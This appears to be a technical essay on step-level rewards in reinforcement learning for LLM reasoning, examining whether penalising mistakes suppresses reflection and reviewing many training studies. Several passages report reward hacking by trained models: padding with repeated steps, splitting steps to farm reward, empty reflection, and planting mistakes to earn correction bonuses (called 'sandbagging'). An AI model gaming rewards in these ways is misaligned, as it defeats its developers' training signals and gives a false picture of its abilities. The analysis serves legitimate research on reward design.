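"Kimi k1.5: Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs" gives two reasons for leaving out the value function. The first is that training becomes much more efficient. The second, offered as a hypothesis, is that a value function might suppress reflection by penalizing mistakes. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 on the AIME, about level with OpenAI's o1, so a model can learn long reasoning without a value function, but this doesn't show that having one would have hurt.

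The same developers added a reward for brevity. Among right answers to a problem, the shortest gets a bonus of 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5, before weighting. Wrong answers get no bonus for being short but lose up to 0.5 for being long. A trace that goes wrong and recovers is usually longer than one that goes straight to the answer, so the brevity reward penalizes many of the detours the developers wanted to protect. They found that it could slow early training, so they switched it on only later.

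### Exact values add no penalty of their own

We can test Kimi's example on the divisibility trace. The value after step 2 was 0.8. Suppose that a third of the time the model makes the false claim about 60, which lowers the value to 0.5, and the rest of the time it finds the right multiple, which raises the value to 0.95. These average to 0.8, as they should. The false claim has an advantage of −0.30, and the right multiple +0.15.

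Now suppose the developers use only an outcome reward and subtract the average reward of 0.8. Every step in a right solution gets +0.2, and every step in a wrong one gets −0.8. Half of the traces with the false claim recover, so on average the claim gets

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.30.

The right multiple leads to a right answer 95% of the time, so on average it gets

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (−0.8) = +0.15.

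These are exactly the advantages an oracle value function would give. As the Kimi developers say, the outcome reward reinforces the wrong step in traces where the model recovers. But it penalizes that step four times as heavily in traces where the model doesn't recover, which their example leaves out.

This is an instance of the policy gradient theorem, a basic result in reinforcement learning. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the model writes step *a* after prefix *s*, and let *R* be the outcome reward. The direction in which to change the model so as to raise its expected reward is

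E[Σ *R* ∇log π(*a*|*s*)],

where the sum runs over the steps of a trace and the expectation over traces that the current model writes. Two changes leave this expectation as it was:

- **Replace *R* with its average.** The term ∇log π(*a*|*s*) depends only on the prefix and the step. We can therefore replace *R* with *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average reward over all the ways the current model might continue from there.
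- **Subtract the value of the prefix.** The probabilities of all possible next steps sum to 1, so Σ π(*a*|*s*) ∇log π(*a*|*s*) = ∇Σ π(*a*|*s*) = 0. Subtracting *V*(*s*), which is the same for every next step, therefore changes nothing on average.

The result is

E[Σ (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) ∇log π(*a*|*s*)],

and *Q* − *V* is the advantage. So exact advantages under the current model give the same expected update as the outcome reward. If exact advantages suppress wrong steps that the model could have learned from, then so does the outcome reward that Kimi's developers prefer.

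The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the move from outcome rewards to step-level advantages as a way of reducing variance. With the outcome reward, the false claim gets either +0.2 or −0.8, so the average over 25 traces that contain it has a standard error of 0.1. An exact value function gives the claim −0.30 every time. The model would learn to avoid the claim sooner with the value function, but it would learn the same thing.

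The noise offers only weak support for the hypothesis. In a small batch, most of the traces with the false claim might happen to recover, and the update would then reinforce a habit of trying things. This might preserve the habit until the model gets better at recovering. But other batches would discourage the habit more than it deserves, and it is hard to recommend a method that depends on luck over one that encourages exploration directly.

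Neither kind of reward reflects how much an approach could improve with practice, which is also a problem. Suppose direct attempts at a problem succeed 20% of the time and exploratory ones only 10%, but with practice the exploratory ones would reach 60%. Both the outcome reward and exact advantages will push the model toward direct attempts, because both depend on how well the current model does. The model may then never get the practice it needs. The Kimi developers seem to have something close to this in mind when they say that exploration is valuable for training. If so, removing the value function doesn't fix the problem.

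The equality holds for a single update in an idealized algorithm. Real algorithms limit how far each update can move the model, and GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. These details could affect exploration, but they don't turn an accurate value function into an extra penalty on mistakes.

### When the value model is wrong

Nobody has exact values for a long trace. PPO predicts them with a second network, the value model. DeepSeek pointed out that this is hard because later steps may revise earlier ones.

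How much a poor prediction matters depends on a setting called λ. PPO usually calculates advantages from the changes in predicted value from one token to the next. If δ(*t*) is the change at token *t*, with the final reward taking the place of the prediction at the end, then

advantage(*t*) = δ(*t*) + λδ(*t* + 1) + λ²δ(*t* + 2) + …

When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted just before token *t*. When λ is 0.95, a change in the prediction 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the advantage depends almost entirely on how the prediction changes over the next few dozen tokens.

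Suppose the value model underrates the chance of recovery and predicts 0.2 after the false claim, when the true value is 0.5. The predicted value falls by 0.6 at the claim, twice as much as it should. On average it must rise by 0.3 later on, as some of the traces turn out well. If that rise comes 100 tokens later, the two settings treat the claim very differently:

| λ | Drop at the false claim | Credit for the later rise | Average advantage |
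|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.95 | −0.60 | +0.002 | −0.60 |

With λ at 0.95, the model gets twice the penalty it should for a mistake it often repairs. Training can therefore suppress exploration even when no one labels a step as wrong. A value model that overestimated the chance of recovery would instead penalize mistakes too little.

DeepSeek's comparison of algorithms fits this account. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* reports training a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active at a time, on the MATH task. PPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, did considerably worse than GRPO, which has no value model. Raising λ to 1.0 brought PPO close to GRPO. PPO therefore did worse at the setting that relied more on intermediate predictions. But DeepSeek compared accuracy, not reflection, and a poor value model also gives wrong estimates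 for steps that have nothing to do with mistakes.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) has more direct evidence about length. It finds that PPO fails on long chains of thought when developers keep λ at 0.95 and start the value model from a trained reward model, a common choice because both networks predict a score for text. The output gets much shorter as soon as training begins, and AIME accuracy drops. The paper attributes the failure to biases in the value model and regards the shorter output as the root cause of the lower accuracy. That last claim rests on the general link between length and accuracy, and a shorter trace doesn't necessarily contain fewer corrections. Still, faulty step-level credit made the model stop reasoning at length in this case.

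*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that setting λ to 1 can also favor shorter responses, whether or not they are correct, and that it adds noise in proportion to response length. This need not contradict the paper that links short traces to λ below 1, because that paper concerns a value model with large errors, while *Concise Reasoning* concerns how PPO averages its loss over the tokens of a response.

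DeepSeek also suggests that PPO could keep traces short for a reason unrelated to mistakes. PPO commonly subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token, based on how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself. If the penalty averages 0.0001 per token, a trace of 10,000 tokens loses 1, as much as it earns for a right answer. GRPO applies its version of this penalty outside the reward. So if traces are shorter under PPO than under GRPO, the value model isn't necessarily the cause.

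A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels can have the same fault as a poor value model. If the model that generated the completions for those labels seldom corrects the mistake about 60, but the model in training usually does, the PRM will penalize step 3 too heavily and keep doing so as the model in training gets better at recovering. VinePPO avoids this because its estimates come from the current model.

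### Penalties that cancel and penalties that don't

Some step rewards change what the model is aiming for, and others only change when it gets the credit. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build on a result from 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell that explains the difference. Take any fixed function Φ, called a potential, that gives each prefix a number. Each step then earns its ordinary reward plus the change in potential:

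step reward = *R* + Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step),

assuming no discount for delay. Over a whole trace, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave only Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. All traces for a problem start from the same point. If Φ also has the same value, say 0, at the end of every trace, then every trace gains or loses the same amount. The new reward ranks them just as the old one did, so whatever was the best strategy before is still the best.

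For the divisibility trace, we can use the earlier values as the potential. The reward is then −0.30 for step 3, +0.45 for step 5, and +0.05 for steps 6 and 7 together. Submitting the answer adds −1 because the potential drops to 0, and +1 because the answer is right. The total is 0.2. A trace that finds the right multiple immediately also totals 0.2, and one that never corrects the mistake totals −0.8.

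A fixed penalty for each wrong step works differently, because nothing later in the trace refunds it. In this table, the penalty is 0.2, and steps 3 and 4 both count as wrong:

| Trace | Outcome reward | With changes in potential | With a fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right multiple at once | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Mistake, later repaired | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mistake, never repaired | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

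Preferring the clean solution to the repaired one becomes a fault when the model can't produce clean solutions reliably and has to choose between exploring and guessing. Suppose direct attempts at a hard problem succeed 20% of the time, while exploratory attempts succeed 60% of the time but contain three more wrong steps on average. If *c* is the penalty for a wrong step, exploring adds 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in expected outcome reward and 3*c* in expected penalties. Once *c* exceeds 0.4/3, or about 0.13, the best strategy is to attempt the problem directly, which fails 80% of the time.

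More accurate labels wouldn't help. Every one of those three steps really is wrong, and the model still does worse by avoiding them.

The threshold also varies by problem. If exploring raises the success rate on a harder problem from 2% to 8%, again with three more wrong steps, it stops being worthwhile at a penalty of 0.02 per wrong step. A penalty of 0.05 would leave exploration worthwhile on the first problem but discourage it on the harder one, even though exploring makes the model four times as likely to solve that problem.

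The model could also respond by exploring more carefully. If it cut the extra wrong steps from three to one, exploring would be worthwhile on the first problem at any penalty up to 0.4. We can't determine from this arithmetic whether a model will learn to do this or stop exploring.

Some common step rewards are far above these thresholds unless the developer scales them down. One formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets the reward for a step to the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct. A step with a probability of 0.95 gets a reward of about −0.05, while one with a probability of 0.05 gets about −3.0. If the outcome reward is 1, the penalty for a single recognized mistake is then almost three times the reward for a right answer. Adding up these logarithms amounts to multiplying the step scores, the method that ranked the divisibility trace below one with the wrong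 answer.

Even with a potential, the cancellation works only if the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that come after it. If it credits step 3 only with that step's own change in potential, the later recovery can't offset an exaggerated loss, as with a low λ.

### Reflection under different step rewards

Zhang and colleagues measured how training on several kinds of step reward affects a model's reflection. Their own PRM predicts *h*(*t*), the probability that step *t* makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The reward for the step is log(1 − *h*(*t*)).

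In the PRM's training data, any solution that ends in the right answer counts as never having reached such a state. The divisibility trace would therefore contain no bad steps, which treats recovered mistakes leniently. But when the PRM scores a new trace, it scores each step using only the text up to that point. If it gives the false claim a 50% chance of being fatal, the reward is log 0.5, or −0.69. Since log(1 − *h*) is never positive, the correction in step 5 can't offset any of this penalty.

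The researchers derive this reward from the result on potentials, with the logarithm of the chance of success as Φ. Its guarantee doesn't really carry over, because their main experiment leaves out the reward for a right answer, so there is no original objective to preserve. The step rewards add up to the logarithm of the PRM's final estimate of the chance that the solution is right, so the model in effect trains on a learned outcome reward spread across the steps.

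One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 57,000 math problems and measured how often nine reflective expressions, such as "wait", "rethink" and "let's check", appeared per 1,000 tokens. With the study's own reward, their frequency rose steadily during training, and so did accuracy on 500 MATH problems. With an ordinary process reward model (PRM), and with one trained to rank steps against each other, the frequency barely grew and accuracy soon collapsed.

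Those two models had learned to exploit the reward by writing long, repetitive outputs. In one example, the model repeats "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" over and over. Reflective words will be rare in such text however the reward treats mistakes, so their rarity here doesn't show that ordinary step scores suppress reflection.

The researchers then changed the formula and kept the rest of the training the same. They replaced the ordinary PRM's score with its logarithm, did the same for the ranking PRM, and tried 1 − *h* in place of log(1 − *h*) for their own:

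| Step reward | Length and reflection | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 − *h*) | Stable, with reflection rising | 77.8% | 43.3% |
| 1 − *h* | Length collapsed, reflection vanished | 71.4% | 13.3% |
| Log of ordinary PRM score | Length collapsed, reflection vanished | 71.4% | 16.6% |
| Log of ranking PRM score | Length collapsed, reflection vanished | 71.4% | 20.0% |

Reflection did disappear here. For the two logarithmic scores, this may be because every step adds a penalty, whether or not it contains a mistake, so a short response gets the smallest penalty. If each step scores 0.9, the total penalty is about 1.05 for ten steps and about 0.11 for one.

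But the sign of the reward doesn't fully explain how much a model learns to reflect. Reflection rose under the reward log(1 − *h*), which is never positive, whereas length collapsed and the model stopped reflecting under 1 − *h*, which is never negative.

The accuracy figures also call for caution, because the AIME has only 30 problems. The new reward's 43.3% is 13 right answers, compared with 9 for training on final answers alone and 10 for combining both rewards. On MATH, the scores were close, with 77.8% for the new reward and 76.2% for final answers alone. These results don't suggest that the step reward lowered accuracy. They also can't show that it made the model reflect more than an outcome reward would have, because the researchers discuss reflection only for the learned rewards. And their word list includes "however", which often has nothing to do with checking.

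*Stop Summation* (2025) found that step rewards produced too much empty reflection. The PRM scored steps with a thinking pattern much higher than other steps, and adding up the scores widened the gap. Training made thinking steps more likely and incorrect solution steps less likely, until the model was "only thinking, not solving". Such a model avoids mistakes by no longer attempting the solution, yet a count of its reflective words would show an increase.

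The same paper describes a collapse caused by the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts to decide whether a reward is better than usual. One choice of baseline penalized responses more for having more steps, even when their overall quality was equal, and the model eventually put everything into a single, very long step. Merging steps this way doesn't necessarily remove any reasoning, so a drop in the number of steps is poor evidence that reflection is being suppressed.

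### Shorter traces and longer ones

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes bad reflection directly in open-ended writing, such as stories and research reports, where there is no answer to check. A language model extracts each passage in which the writing model identifies a problem in its draft and proposes a fix. The passage scores +1 if the problem is real and the fix suits the assignment and appears in the final text, and −1 otherwise. The process reward is the average of these scores, and it counts only if the finished text at least ties with a good reference text.

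An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way wrote reasoning traces 20% shorter than those from the same training without the process reward. Its score on a writing benchmark rose from 82.2 to 83.8. A measure of how well its reflections met the three criteria rose from 0.66 to 0.81, which is unsurprising because the reward used the same criteria.

This reward made the model reason less, but it appears to have removed mainly the useless reasoning. It also isn't a penalty on mistakes, because the model loses no reward for a flaw in the draft that it finds and fixes, and it can get the +1 only when the draft has a real flaw. Applied to the divisibility trace, the same rule would neither reward nor penalize step 3, and would reward step 5.

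Averaging reflection scores still discourages some worthwhile checks. If a trace has one reflection that is certain to pass, adding a second with an 80% chance of passing lowers the expected average from 1 to 0.9. The model therefore scores highest by voicing only the doubts it is surest about. That may suit writing, where an unnecessary revision can spoil a good text, but in mathematics a check that finds an error one time in five can be worth making.

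The researchers used the 2025 AIME to test for side effects. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 64.8% over the reinforcement learning stage, versus 66.8% to 65.5% for a model that had learned from ordinary traces and trained without the process reward. The difference is small and the two models started from different data, so it is at most a hint that learning to reflect less on writing tasks affected reasoning elsewhere.

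Process rewards went with longer reasoning in a comparison by Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a deduction if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They compared this with an outcome reward and with mixtures of the two:

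| Reward | Accuracy | Deviation from reference length, in steps | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 3.00 | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 3.64 | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 6.49 | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 3.49 | 60% |

Accuracy covers all 1,319 test questions, and the other two measures cover a sample of 45. In the results, the process-only model strayed furthest from the reference length, and its traces were the least likely to be logically consistent. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the model produced more valid steps and a length closer to the reference. The researchers describe the model as repeating steps and sometimes drifting off course before returning to the correct calculation.

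This is weak evidence against the claim that process rewards suppress detours, because the reward penalizes a wrong step only lightly. A wrong step lowers the share of matching steps, but the model can raise it again by adding more steps that match. The divisibility trace has five correct steps out of seven (71%) by the labels in *Beyond the First Error*, and repeating three of the correct ones would raise the share to 80%. Critics of PRMs warn about this kind of padding, and it could explain the repeated steps.

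The reward also may not have worked as intended. On the 45 questions, 64% of the process-only model's steps matched the reference, compared with 77% for the outcome-only model and 79% before training, so training with the process reward apparently lowered the match rate it was supposed to raise. Each result comes from a single training run, and the 22% and 40% figures represent only 10 and 18 of the 45 traces. GSM8K solutions are also so short that a model has little need to backtrack.

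### No experiment isolates the penalty at scale

To test the argument properly, researchers would have to train the same large model twice, with the same outcome reward, step boundaries and grader, and penalize mistakes the model later corrects in only one of the runs. They would compare how often the model makes mistakes, what share of them it corrects and how well it does on hard problems. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind at scale. The studies above change the grader, the formula or the whole algorithm at once, and they mostly count words or tokens instead of corrections.

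The nearest thing is a comparison of penalties in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and rewards both right answers and steps that raise the model's confidence in the right answer. One version adds no penalty, and another subtracts a fixed amount for every step. A third version penalizes only traces that are longer than the median right answer to the same problem, and divides the penalty evenly among their steps:

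| Penalty | MATH | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 2,594 | 32.5% | 8,027 |
| Fixed amount per step | 83.7% | 1,276 | 25.2% | 3,264 |
| Excess length only | 86.4% | 2,064 | 32.9% | 6,568 |

The fixed penalty shortened AIME traces by 59% and lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, to slightly below the 26.7% the model scored before training. On the easier MATH problems, accuracy fell by only 2 points, which fits the prediction that accuracy would fall more on harder problems. However, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose slightly, from 42.7% to 43.0%, which doesn't fit.

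The experiment penalizes every step equally, whether it is right or wrong, so it can't show what a penalty on mistakes alone would do. Such a penalty might do less damage, because it wouldn't penalize correct derivations, but it could do more if the model makes most of its mistakes while exploring.

The third version also penalizes steps, but it did not reduce accuracy. Its penalty depends on how long the model's correct answers to each problem tend to be, so the model isn't penalized more for a hard problem that needs a long search than for an easy one. This is consistent with the calculation for exploratory attempts, in which a penalty small enough for one problem was too large for another.

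## Step rewards that leave room for correction

Researchers have tried several ways of rewarding steps without discouraging useful mistakes. Some methods avoid penalizing the steps before the first mistake, and some reward progress toward the answer. Others reward the correction itself or grade only the finished solution.

The divisibility trace shows how a rule treats a correction that leads to the right answer. Now suppose steps 1 to 5 stay the same, but step 6 wrongly counts 4 multiples of 30 and step 7 gives 22. The correction in step 5 is as good as before, but the final answer is now wrong.

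### Protecting the steps before the mistake

An outcome reward penalizes every step of a failed solution, including those before the first error. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, 34% of the steps came before the first error.

They also tested whether these openings were worth keeping. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, the model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model wrote 32 continuations from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem. Even if the openings don't help, a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 91% chance of failing all 32 attempts and a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024.

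The method uses a process reward model (PRM) only to find the first error in solutions with wrong answers. Every token in a solution with a correct answer gets a reward of 1. In a solution with a wrong answer, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward.

Suppose a group contains two right solutions and two wrong ones, one that stops at 25 and one that ends in 22, and that all steps are equally long. The average step rewards of the four solutions are 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.14, so the group average is about 0.60. Steps in the right solutions get +0.40. In the wrong ones, the two opening counts get −0.10 and every step from step 3 onward gets −0.60. The protected opening counts are still penalized slightly, although the researchers raise such negative values to zero for their most capable model. If all four solutions had stopped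 at 25, the opening counts would have gotten +0.25 and the later steps −0.25, but an outcome reward would have given no training signal.

This design does little to encourage later corrections. In the trace that ends in 23, the false claim about 60 gets the same +0.40 as its correction. In the trace that ends in 22, the correction gets the same −0.60 as the false claim. An outcome reward minus its average would have given that correction −0.50, so the new rule penalizes corrections in failed solutions slightly more.

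Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on eight sets of problems was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than with GRPO and an outcome reward. When they instead mixed the PRM's average step score into the reward, all three models did worse than with GRPO, so the location of the first error was useful even though the raw scores weren't. However, two of the models were base models and the third ran with its thinking mode off, so the results may not apply to traces with a lot of backtracking.

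The models also learned to exploit the reward. The program recognized steps by labels such as "Step 4", so a model could split one large faulty step into many small ones, most of which came before the error and earned a reward. The researchers reduced this by not rewarding the last part of each correct opening, a stretch as long as the problem statement. On a trace as short as the divisibility example, that would remove most of the protection.

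### Rewarding progress

Before long traces became common, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argued in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) that a step reward should measure progress, because a model may need to write trivial or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. They defined progress as how much the step changes the rate at which another model, the prover, completes the solution correctly.

The prover has to differ from the model in training, or the bonus adds nothing, because exact advantages under the current model give the same average update as the outcome reward. A prover that is too weak fails from every prefix, and one that is too strong succeeds from every prefix, so neither one's success rate separates good steps from bad. When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate, the model learned only to rephrase the question.

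One kind of prover makes four attempts with the original model and succeeds if any of them does. Using this prover penalizes a mistake less when it is easy to repair. Suppose a wrong step in a hard problem lowers the success rate of a single attempt from 0.10 to 0.02. The prover's success rate then falls from 0.34 to 0.08, a drop more than three times as large. In the divisibility trace, the false claim in step 3 lowers the single-attempt rate from 0.8 to 0.5, but the prover's rate only from 0.998 to 0.938. The claim therefore gets a progress bonus of about −0.06, and the correction gets about +0.06.

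The training signal for a step is the model's own chance of success after the step, plus a multiple of the progress bonus. The correction's bonus goes only to that step, so it doesn't cancel the small loss on the false claim. The bonus also doesn't depend on the final answer, so the correction gains just as much in the trace that ends in 22.

Setlur and colleagues used this reward to train Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH problems. Both were more than 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller one needed about a sixth as many training samples to match the outcome-only result. The 2-billion-parameter model worked better as the prover in training both models. Each step was a single line of an ordinary solution, so these experiments show that progress can be a useful reward but provide little evidence about backtracking.

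Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to long traces in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They divide a trace into episodes, stretches of reasoning between words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". To measure progress, they stop the model after each episode and make it answer immediately. An episode counts as progress if it makes a right answer more likely, even if it doesn't contain a better solution than the last one.

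A 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 often failed to make progress from one episode to the next. In traces with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy didn't rise steadily and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers worked better than continuing.

The divisibility trace has two episodes, lines 1 to 4 and lines 5 to 7. Suppose the model, when it has to answer immediately, is correct 40% of the time with no reasoning, 5% of the time after line 4 and always after line 7. Progress is then −0.35 for the first episode and +0.95 for the second. Progress penalizes an uncorrected mistake more than value does. The value after line 4 was 0.5 because the model often corrects itself if it can continue, but a model that has to answer right after writing 25 will nearly always say 25.

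During reinforcement learning, the model writes a random number of episodes, then answers immediately in half of the samples and keeps reasoning in the other half. The algorithm compares the rewards from the two halves. On five sets of problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained this way averaged 55.9% and 47.1%, compared with 55.0% and 46.0% with an outcome reward. Qu and colleagues correctly describe this as two to three times the gain from outcome rewards, but those gains were only 0.5 and 1.1 points. A plain length penalty lowered the first model's average from 54.5% to 50.8%.

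Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, repeated the comparison and added a method of their own. These are average accuracies on the same five benchmarks, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Model | Outcome reward | Qu and colleagues' method | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
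| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

In this replication, the older progress reward shortened traces for all three models but improved accuracy for only one.

Ai and colleagues also think the older reward has a loophole, which they call sandbagging. They write the bonus for a segment as the final reward minus the model's success rate when the segment begins. In the divisibility trace, the second segment starts with a success rate of 0.05 and ends in a correct answer, so its bonus is 0.95. If the model had made no mistake and started that segment at 0.90, the bonus would have been 0.10. A model could therefore collect larger bonuses by making mistakes and then recovering.

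Whether training would encourage this depends on which text gets the bonus. Their formula applies a segment's bonus only to that segment's own tokens. The mistake in lines 1 to 4 raises the bonus for lines 5 to 7, but lines 1 to 4 get 0.60 with or without that bonus. Subtracting a number that depends only on the prefix also leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason that subtracting the prefix's value does. The loophole would matter more if the algorithm also credited earlier text with later bonuses.

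SHAPE's own bonus is γΦ(end) − Φ(start), where Φ is the model's success rate when it must answer immediately, and γ falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. With γ = 1, lines 1 to 4 get −0.35 with the mistake and +0.50 without it, so the bonus penalizes the mistake immediately. The deduction for length is proportional to Φ(end), so it is small for long segments when the model is still far from an answer. This leaves more room for exploration than a fixed penalty per token.

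*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) uses a simpler measure. It cuts the trace at several lengths and checks the answer at each point. Extra reasoning gets a bonus if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty if it does the opposite. The second half of the divisibility trace would earn the bonus, and further checking that left 23 unchanged would earn nothing.

### Rewarding the correction itself

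Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, reward good reflection directly. A language model such as GPT-4o reads the whole trace and judges its reflections by five principles:

1. **Truthfulness.** The reflection doesn't call a right step wrong or a wrong step right.
2. **Constructiveness.** It proposes a valid correction or a specific next step.
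3. **Specificity.** It identifies exactly where the error is.
4. **Substantiveness.** It checks the work rigorously, for example by deriving a formula again.
5. **Information gain.** It breaks a loop or opens a new path instead of repeating earlier text.

The judge gives a score from 0 to 10. A reflection that fails the first principle scores at most 2. A vague or ineffective check gets 3 to 5, a successful correction gets 6 to 8, and a check by a different method or a major simplification gets 9 or 10. Step 5 of the divisibility trace identifies the error and fixes it, so it should score 6 to 8. But the score applies to the whole trace, so the false claim in step 3 is rewarded along with the correction.

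Before this stage, the model learns from its own critiques of earlier solutions, but only from those that end in the right answer. The two stages together raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks from 47.2% to 50.7%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 58.5% to 65.1%. Training the smaller model on either outcome rewards or reflection scores alone stalled at about 42% to 44% on the 2024 AIME, while combining them peaked at nearly 49%. The combined version scores 44.2% in the table of final results, so much of its lead depends on when training stops.

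The evidence that reflection itself improved is mixed. Wang and colleagues measure the share of reflective words that occur in responses with right answers. This share rises with accuracy even if the model reflects exactly as before. For example, if every response contains ten reflective words, the share equals accuracy.

They also had the 7-billion-parameter model critique another model's solutions to the 2024 AIME, of which 23.3% were right. One round of correction by the original model lowered accuracy to 20.0%, while correction by the trained model raised it to 50.0%, fixing nine wrong answers and spoiling one right answer. The training clearly made the model a better critic. But the trained model solves 63.1% of these problems from scratch, so it may have fixed some answers by solving the problem again without locating the error.

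*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* separates the mistake from the correction. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes solution steps, error-detection steps and fixed steps, and trains the model in two stages. First, the model learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. Then it sees a correct prefix followed by a wrong step, and learns to prefer a continuation that flags and fixes the error to one that carries on. If *c* is the correcting continuation, *w* is the wrong one and *s* is everything before them, including the mistake, the second loss is

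−log σ(β[log(π(*c*|*s*)/π₀(*c*|*s*)) − log(π(*w*|*s*)/π₀(*w*|*s*))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy, β sets the strength of the preference and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write *c* and less likely to write *w*.

For the divisibility problem, the first stage would make "the least common multiple is 30" more likely and the false claim about 60 less likely. The second stage would take the false claim as given, without rewarding the model for writing it, and make "Wait, 30 is divisible by both" more likely than the subtraction in step 4.

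Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. The first stage alone raised it by 0.9 and 0.3 points, so the second stage added only 0.2 and 0.4. Some of that added gain could come from the extra training. A version that included GPT-4o's explanations of the errors did slightly better.

Flagging more errors didn't lead to more correct answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the earlier method S²R flagged 54.6% of wrong steps and scored 48.7% on MATH, while the new method flagged 33.2% and scored 51.0%. One limitation is that every correction in the training data comes right after the mistake, but in a long trace the model may need to return to a claim it made hundreds of steps earlier.

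### Mistakes made in order to correct them

A reward for corrections gives the model a reason to have something to correct. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a right answer reached through a correction earns a bonus *b*. If a clean attempt succeeds with probability *c*, and an attempt with a planted mistake succeeds with probability *p*, planting the mistake pays when

*p*(1 + *b*) > *c*, or *b* > *c*/*p* − 1.

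In the divisibility example, the clean route succeeds 95% of the time and the mistaken one 50%, so the bonus would have to exceed 0.9 to make the mistaken route worthwhile. But a planted mistake is probably much easier to repair than a real one. If the model succeeded 94% of the time after planting one, a bonus of just over 0.01 would be enough. The required bonus shrinks as the model gets better at correcting itself.

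There is some evidence that models learn to exploit rewards for correction. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a reward for correcting a flawed first answer after a challenge, and its developers observed models making the first answer worse to exploit it. In the experiments the paper reports, however, first-answer accuracy rose in every version, including one with no reward for corrections. This rules out an obvious decline in first answers, but a model could still have improved them less than it was able to.

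The reflection scores used by Wang and colleagues leave part of this loophole open. Planting and fixing a mistake would score 6 to 8, more than the 3 to 5 for a superficial check of a correct solution. But checking the solution by a different method would score 9 or 10, so a model could still earn the most without planting a mistake. Wang and colleagues also warn that the model might become overcautious and try to correct valid steps.

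A common safeguard is to reward reflection only when the final answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this after a training run in which rewards for the model's behavior kept rising while accuracy fell. The safeguard doesn't stop a model from earning the reward by planting a mistake, fixing it and submitting the right answer, which is the case in the formula above.

Withholding the reward from the mistake works better. *ScRPO* (2025) gives the model one of its failed solutions and asks it to reflect and try again. If the new answer is right, only the reflection gets credit, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. The step-level preference method also gives the wrong step no credit, because it treats that step as part of the prompt.

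Rewards that compare answers at different points have their own threshold for when an early mistake increases the total reward. Suppose the method from *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* uses two stopping points, gives 1 for each right answer, and adds λ when a wrong answer becomes right. A trace that is right at both points receives 2, and one that is wrong and then right receives 1 + λ, so the early mistake increases the total only if λ is greater than 1.

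A model can also exploit a reward for criticism without making any mistakes. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to critique answers began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

### Grading the finished solution

Reasoning models usually write a short solution after their long reasoning, so a grader can judge that solution strictly and leave the exploratory text ungraded. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* partly does this, with different rules for right and wrong answers.

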